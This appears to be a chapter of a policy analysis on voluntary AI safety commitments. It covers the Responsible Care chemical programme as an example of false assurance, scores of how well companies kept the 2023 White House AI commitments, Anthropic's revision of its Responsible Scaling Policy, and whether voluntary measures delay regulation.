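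But the parties must first agree on a question with a definite answer. They might be able to ask whether a training run used more than a certain amount of computing power. Asking how much AI is speeding up a developer's research would not work, since METR needed 11 weeks and a good deal of judgement to answer that. Even a valid proof can miss what matters, for instance if a developer finds a way to train a dangerous model with less computing power than the limit.

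Repeated yes-or-no verdicts can also leak secrets. Ten well-chosen yes-or-no questions are enough to identify one of 1,024 possible values, so a rival that could keep asking whether a model scored above a given threshold would soon know its score. To prevent this, the parties would have to fix the questions beforehand and limit how often anyone could ask them. Those limits would make it harder to investigate something unexpected, which an evaluator inside the company can do the same day.

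## When voluntary steps mislead, lapse or delay regulation

Most promises by AI developers come without a sealed facility, or even an outside evaluator, to check whether they are kept. An unchecked promise can do harm even if it leaks no information and doesn't prompt rivals to speed up. The public may worry less even though the company has changed very little, or the company may drop the promise after others have begun to rely on it. Lawmakers may also delay a rule they would otherwise have passed, leaving no rule in place if the promise turns out to be empty.

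### What Responsible Care changed

The best-studied case of false assurance comes from American chemical companies. In 1984, a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the whole industry's reputation. Most people did not distinguish one chemical company from another, so the conduct of careless companies hurt the reputation of careful ones. In 1989 the Chemical Manufacturers Association, the main trade association, started a programme called Responsible Care and made it a condition of membership.

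Members agreed to follow six codes containing more than 100 management practices. A company had to have a programme for reducing waste, for example, but could decide how much waste to cut. Each company assessed its own progress once a year, and its chief executive signed the result. No outsider had to check it. The association, whose approach one of its board members described as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", had not expelled anyone for falling short.

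King and Lenox's *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* compared members with non-members between 1987 and 1996, using the toxic emissions reports that American factories must file with the government. The data covered 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 companies, of which 130 were members in 1990 and 160 in 1996. King and Lenox weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, estimated normal emissions for each facility's size and branch of the industry, and measured how far the facility was above or below that level, so a company could not look clean just because it was small or made harmless products.

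Dirtier companies were more likely to join. Someone comparing two otherwise similar companies should therefore have been slightly more worried about the member.

Members also improved no faster than non-members, and perhaps more slowly. Relative to similar facilities, their annual improvement was about a tenth of a standard deviation lower. This difference was not statistically significant when King and Lenox compared each company only with itself, partly because few companies joined or left in those years. A comparison of total emissions was more robust. After 1990, non-members' annual rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points, while members' rose by less than 2.

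King and Lenox suggest that the programme acted as a smoke screen. Without a common code, each company would have responded to public pressure in its own way, and outsiders could have learned from the differences. Membership made the companies look alike, and it let a member argue after an accident that it had followed accepted practice.

King and Lenox urge caution about concluding that the programme made members worse. Members may have reported their emissions more carefully, which would have made them look dirtier at the start. The whole industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half, and the programme may have contributed by drawing attention to companies that stayed out. Later research by Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger also found that members' plants polluted more than comparable ones, but had fewer accidents.

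Defenders of self-regulation can reply that Responsible Care began without the features that make such programmes work. King himself argues in the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that effective programmes rely on pressure from campaigners or the threat of regulation, and often use third parties to check compliance. He also cites a federal report as saying that his research with Lenox helped Responsible Care improve. Nick Basta later wrote in the trade magazine Chemical Processing that the programme had mandatory compliance and auditing.

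American nuclear power companies' own scheme had stronger backing. Their industry body twice gave its assessment of a member to the federal regulator, which ordered a shutdown in one case. The White House Accord of 2026 is somewhere between the two because it has an outside evaluator but no regulator backing it.

### Scoring the 2023 White House commitments

Seven AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House in July 2023. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company limits access to its model weights to the staff who need it. They looked for answers in each company's own publications up to the end of 2024. Two researchers separately scored all 16 companies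 on every question, agreed on 76 per cent of the 480 scores, and settled the rest with their colleagues.

The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI did best with 83 per cent, followed by Anthropic with 80, Google with 77 and Microsoft with 73. Apple came last with 13 per cent, though it also had the least time. Average scores varied even more between commitments than between companies.

| Commitment | Average score | What explains it |
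|---|---|---|
| Marking AI-made audio and images | 92% | Half the companies make neither and pass automatically, while the other half average 84% |
| Rewarding outsiders who report flaws | 34% | Eight companies score zero |
| Protecting model weights | 17% | Eleven companies score zero and none gets full marks |

A zero means the researchers found no adequate public evidence, not that the company broke its promise. The companies had agreed to report publicly under only one of the eight commitments, and a company that described its security in full would help thieves. But at least one company gave a satisfactory public answer to each security question, so the others could probably have disclosed more.

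High scores also need careful reading, because every question counts equally. All 16 companies described what their models can do, which also helps sell the models, but only Anthropic publicly described a programme for detecting threats from insiders. Wang and colleagues also gave a company credit for a good step even when its other actions worked against that step. Meta, for example, got the point for protecting children because it works with child-safety organisations, although its encrypted messaging prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

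The scores also don't show whether the pledge changed anyone's behaviour, since many companies may already have been doing what they promised. The evidence is weakest on protection against model theft, where a foreign government would most want it. Beijing has much more reason to worry about the theft of a powerful model than about whether an image carries a watermark.

Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments specify which kinds of company they apply to and what evidence would show that a company has kept them. They also suggest that companies publish a report six months after signing on what they did about each commitment. A company could include what it was doing before it signed, so that readers can see what changed.

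### What Anthropic promised in 2023 and in 2026

Vague commitments are easy to keep on paper. Anthropic made a much more precise one in 2023 and then withdrew much of it.

Anthropic (2023) promised in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy to pause training or delay releases whenever its safeguards were inadequate for its models' abilities. It would test for dangerous abilities each time a model's effective compute grew fourfold, and every three months to catch later improvements. It would stop training if a test showed a model nearing the next level of danger before the matching safeguards were ready. Anthropic also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause.

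Anthropic wrote in a footnote that other companies' dangerous models would not make it acceptable for its own to be dangerous. It allowed for loosening its rules only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent.

Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling*, which welcomed the British government's support for such policies, described the promise to pause as perhaps the most notable part of the company's own policy. In May 2025, its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards.

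Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 24 February 2026. It separated the company's own plans from more ambitious measures for the whole industry, which Anthropic said it "cannot commit to following" unilaterally. Anthropic promised to delay development only in certain situations involving a "highly capable" model, such as one that could achieve two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, in one year.

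| Situation | Promise in 2023 | Promise in February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic has a clear lead | Pause or delay until safeguards are ready | Delay as needed, for as long as it believes it has a significant lead |
| The race is close and every capable rival can make a strong safety case | The same | Delay until it at least matches their overall reduction of risk |
| The race is close and one capable rival is careless | The same, except in an extreme emergency | No promise to delay |

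The last row matters most, because a company has the strongest incentive to cut corners in a close race with a careless rival. In the payoff tables for the two kinds of race, a developer that holds back while its rival races gets 0. Anthropic promised in 2023 to accept something like that outcome, but dropped the promise in 2026.

The remaining promises depend on Anthropic's judgement of its rivals. The company needs strong evidence that they are being careful, or clear evidence that none of them will soon have a comparable model. It admits that it will often lack this information. Evaluators working inside several companies could provide some of it.

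### The case for and against the revision

Anthropic (2026) explained the change by saying that its danger thresholds were much more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing did not prove that the risk was high. A longer laboratory trial that it supported also gave ambiguous results. By the time such studies finish, more powerful models are available.

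Anthropic had also hoped that reaching a threshold would persuade governments and other companies to act, but the US government had shifted its focus to competitiveness and growth. Some of the safeguards Anthropic might later need were beyond the ability of any single company. Researchers at RAND, an American think tank, had judged that security able to stop the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies.

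Anthropic could have technically kept the promise by defining the higher safeguards so loosely that it would always meet them, but it said this would have undermined the policy's purpose.

These are good reasons to admit that one company can't make AI safe, but weaker reasons to withdraw the promise to pause, because a company that can't build a safeguard can still stop training the model that needs it. Anthropic instead justified the withdrawal by arguing that if it paused while careless developers carried on, they would set the pace of development and it would lose its ability to do safety research. That argument is reasonable, but Anthropic conceded that this situation had not yet arisen.

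The company added several things in return:

- It would publish a risk report every three to six months, covering its public models and any internal ones that pose significant extra risk.
- It would publish a roadmap of safety goals and openly grade its own progress.
- It would seek outside review whenever a report covered a highly capable model and contained redactions that kept readers from judging the risk for themselves.
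- Its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body with a say in choosing directors, would have to approve any report that relied heavily on rivals' risks to justify going ahead.

In April 2026 Anthropic also gave the trust the power to request outside reviews and approve the reviewers. These additions have had some effect. For example, METR could contradict Anthropic's August risk report because the company had published its reasoning.

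In its assessment *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the AI governance research centre GovAI welcomes the greater transparency but notes that the reports and roadmaps still rely largely on what the company says about itself. It also worries that other developers will use the revision as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. On balance, it prefers honesty about constraints to promises that a company won't keep.

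Critics of Anthropic can argue that a promise to pause is useful only when pausing would require a major sacrifice, and that the company withdrew its promise before then. Anthropic had also narrowed its stricter security standard in May 2025, the same month it first activated the standard, so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders. The company called this a minor revision, but a rival could fairly suspect that requirements tend to loosen as they begin to constrain a company.

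Anthropic's decision to delay its next large training run in November 2026 counts in its favour, because no published promise clearly required it. The company had clarified in April that it remained free to pause whenever it saw fit. That freedom has some value to a company that wants to act well, but a rival cannot base its plans on a pause that remains optional.

### Whether a withdrawn promise leaves less trust than none

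Suppose a rival initially puts the probability that a developer is trustworthy at 0.4. If 80 per cent of trustworthy developers and 60 per cent of untrustworthy ones would promise to pause, hearing the promise raises the rival's estimate to 0.47. If the developer later withdraws the promise, the rival's new estimate depends on how likely each type of developer was to withdraw.

| Trustworthy developers that would withdraw | Untrustworthy developers that would withdraw | Rival's estimate after a withdrawal |
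|---|---|---|
| 30% | 70% | 0.28 |
| 60% | 70% | 0.43 |

In the first case, the developer ends up less trusted than before it promised anything. In the second, conditions have changed so much that most trustworthy developers would also withdraw, so the rival learns little from the withdrawal.

Anthropic's revision has features of both. The company announced it openly, explained it and kept part of the promise, which an untrustworthy developer might not have done. But Anthropic had foreseen competitive pressure. When it wrote the emergency exception in 2023, it considered reckless competitors and chose to make the exception narrow.

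The revision also gives rivals a reason to discount other companies' promises. Anthropic rewrote its original policy after 29 months. If a rival thinks a promise has a one-in-four chance of lapsing each year, it should put the chance of the promise lasting three years at only about 42 per cent. A developer that can't foresee conditions that far ahead might do better to promise restraint on one named training run, which it can complete before circumstances change.

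### Making a promise harder to withdraw

The easiest improvement would be a notice period. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy lets the company publish a change on the day it takes effect. Governments usually give each other more time. The United States, for example, had to give six months' notice before it left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002. Six months would give rivals, customers and lawmakers time to adjust, and staff time to object. Giving notice would be inconvenient if a company had to weaken a promise in a sudden emergency, but it could keep a narrow exception for that.

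Contracts can add a financial penalty. Anthropic used them in 2023 to extend its safety rules to its distributors, and a contract could bind Anthropic itself in the same way. In the prisoner's dilemma described at the start, a developer gains 1 more by racing than by holding back if its rival holds back, and 2 more if its rival races. A penalty of 1.5 for racing would make the developer hold back whenever it expected its rival to, and a penalty above 2 would make it hold back whatever its rival did.

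Finding someone who would enforce the contract is difficult. Most customers would rather have the new model than compensation for its release, and they or a friendly charity might agree to waive the penalty. A developer could instead place money with a trustee, who would give it away if an evaluator certified a breach. The sum would have to be very large to matter to a frontier developer.

A company can also give someone inside it the power to block changes to its commitments. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy propose revisions, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The trust could provide a much stronger check if it had a veto over any change that weakened a commitment. But formal powers can fail under pressure. OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, but most of the staff threatened to leave, and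 he returned within five days of his dismissal.

Legal liability works best against companies that secretly break a promise. California's SB 53 forbids large frontier developers to make materially false or misleading statements about whether they are following their frameworks, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. That is little for a company with billions in revenue, though a public finding that it had lied would harm it more. Investors and consumer-protection agencies may also be able to sue over false claims.

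Under SB 53, a developer can still weaken its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. A law that punished every withdrawal would probably lead companies to promise less, or to write commitments as vague as many of those from 2023. It may be better to penalize only false statements and unannounced changes, so that companies remain willing to make specific promises.

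### Whether voluntary steps delay the law

A promise that lapses does more damage if it has already persuaded people that they don't need a law. *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* (Malhotra, Monin and Tomz, 2018) reports experiments on how voters, activists and government officials respond when companies adopt voluntary environmental programmes. Even relatively modest programmes made all three groups less inclined to seek much stricter regulation.

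The effect was strongest when every company in an industry took part. A single AI developer that admits evaluators should therefore weaken demand for a law less than a joint agreement like the White House Accord would. Recruiting more firms to a voluntary measure makes it more useful, but also makes a law seem less necessary.

The public can be better off when voluntary measures prevent a law. The economists John Maxwell, Thomas Lyon and Steven Hackett showed in 2000 that companies can head off regulation by improving just enough that campaigning for it is no longer worth the cost. Suppose a strict law would be worth 10 to the public and campaigning for it would cost 4, for a net gain of 6. If companies voluntarily adopt measures worth 7, the law would add only 3, so nobody campaigns. The public gets 7 instead of 6.

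The outcome is much worse if the measures appear to be worth 7 but are really worth 3, because the campaign still stops and the public gets only 3. If the companies later withdraw the measures, the public gets nothing until somebody starts a new campaign. This kind of delay is therefore most dangerous when the measures give false assurance and are easy to withdraw.

The experiments measured people's preferences about environmental rules, not whether legislatures passed them. In AI, voluntary safety frameworks came before disclosure laws in California and New York and the EU's code of practice, and Anthropic counts those measures as successes for its policy. They show that voluntary steps don't block all regulation. But Malhotra and colleagues tested a narrower claim, which could still hold for AI. Existing company disclosures could make legislators more willing to pass a disclosure law but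 less interested in stricter limits.

California's history leaves it unclear whether voluntary steps delay regulation. The governor vetoed the tougher SB 1047 a year before he signed the disclosure law, which is consistent with such an effect. But his main objection was that SB 1047 singled out models by their size and cost instead of by how people used them, so he might have vetoed it even if no company had a safety framework.

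The federal record is more worrying. The companies that signed the 2023 commitments said they intended to follow them until regulations on the same issues took effect. More than three years later, Congress had passed no general law on those issues, and the companies had signed another voluntary agreement. David Sacks presented the Accord as proof that they were accepting responsibility, and the experiments suggest that people find this sort of argument persuasive. Still, President Trump opposed strict regulation for other reasons, so the Accord may not have displaced any law that was likely to pass.

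Karpf (2026) argues in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that AI companies should not set the pace at all. He believes Amodei's concern is genuine but secondary to his commercial ambitions, and says that Amodei's proposals would all benefit Anthropic. Karpf is especially doubtful about embedded evaluators because they lack the legal backing that bank supervisors have.

Karpf also objects that pay would compromise the evaluators' independence. He says he keeps seeing Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. If evaluators earn similar salaries, he argues, the money will come from funders with a stake in Anthropic. If they earn a fifth as much for similar work, many will eventually apply for a job at the company they are supposed to be checking. He thinks the result would look more like Arthur Andersen's relationship with Enron than like modern bank supervision. Andersen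 was the accounting firm that audited Enron, an energy company that collapsed in 2001 after hiding its debts.

Amodei had already asked governments to require evaluators at every frontier company, so Karpf overstates his case when he writes that Amodei wants the industry to regulate itself. Amodei's November warning about companies that retreat from voluntary commitments applies to Anthropic's own revision. In version 3.0, Anthropic also said that third-party governance of all the relevant developers was probably the best way to carry out its industry-wide recommendations. Karpf and Amodei disagree more about how much influence Anthropic should have over a law than about whether to have one.

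The Enron comparison also shows that requiring outside audits by law isn't enough. American law required Enron to have an outside auditor, but Enron chose and paid Arthur Andersen, and also bought lucrative consulting services from it. In 2002 Congress barred auditors from selling most such services to the companies they audit and created a board to inspect auditors. A law that requires AI developers to give evaluators access will have to settle who chooses the evaluators, who pays them and how soon they may work for a company they have examined.
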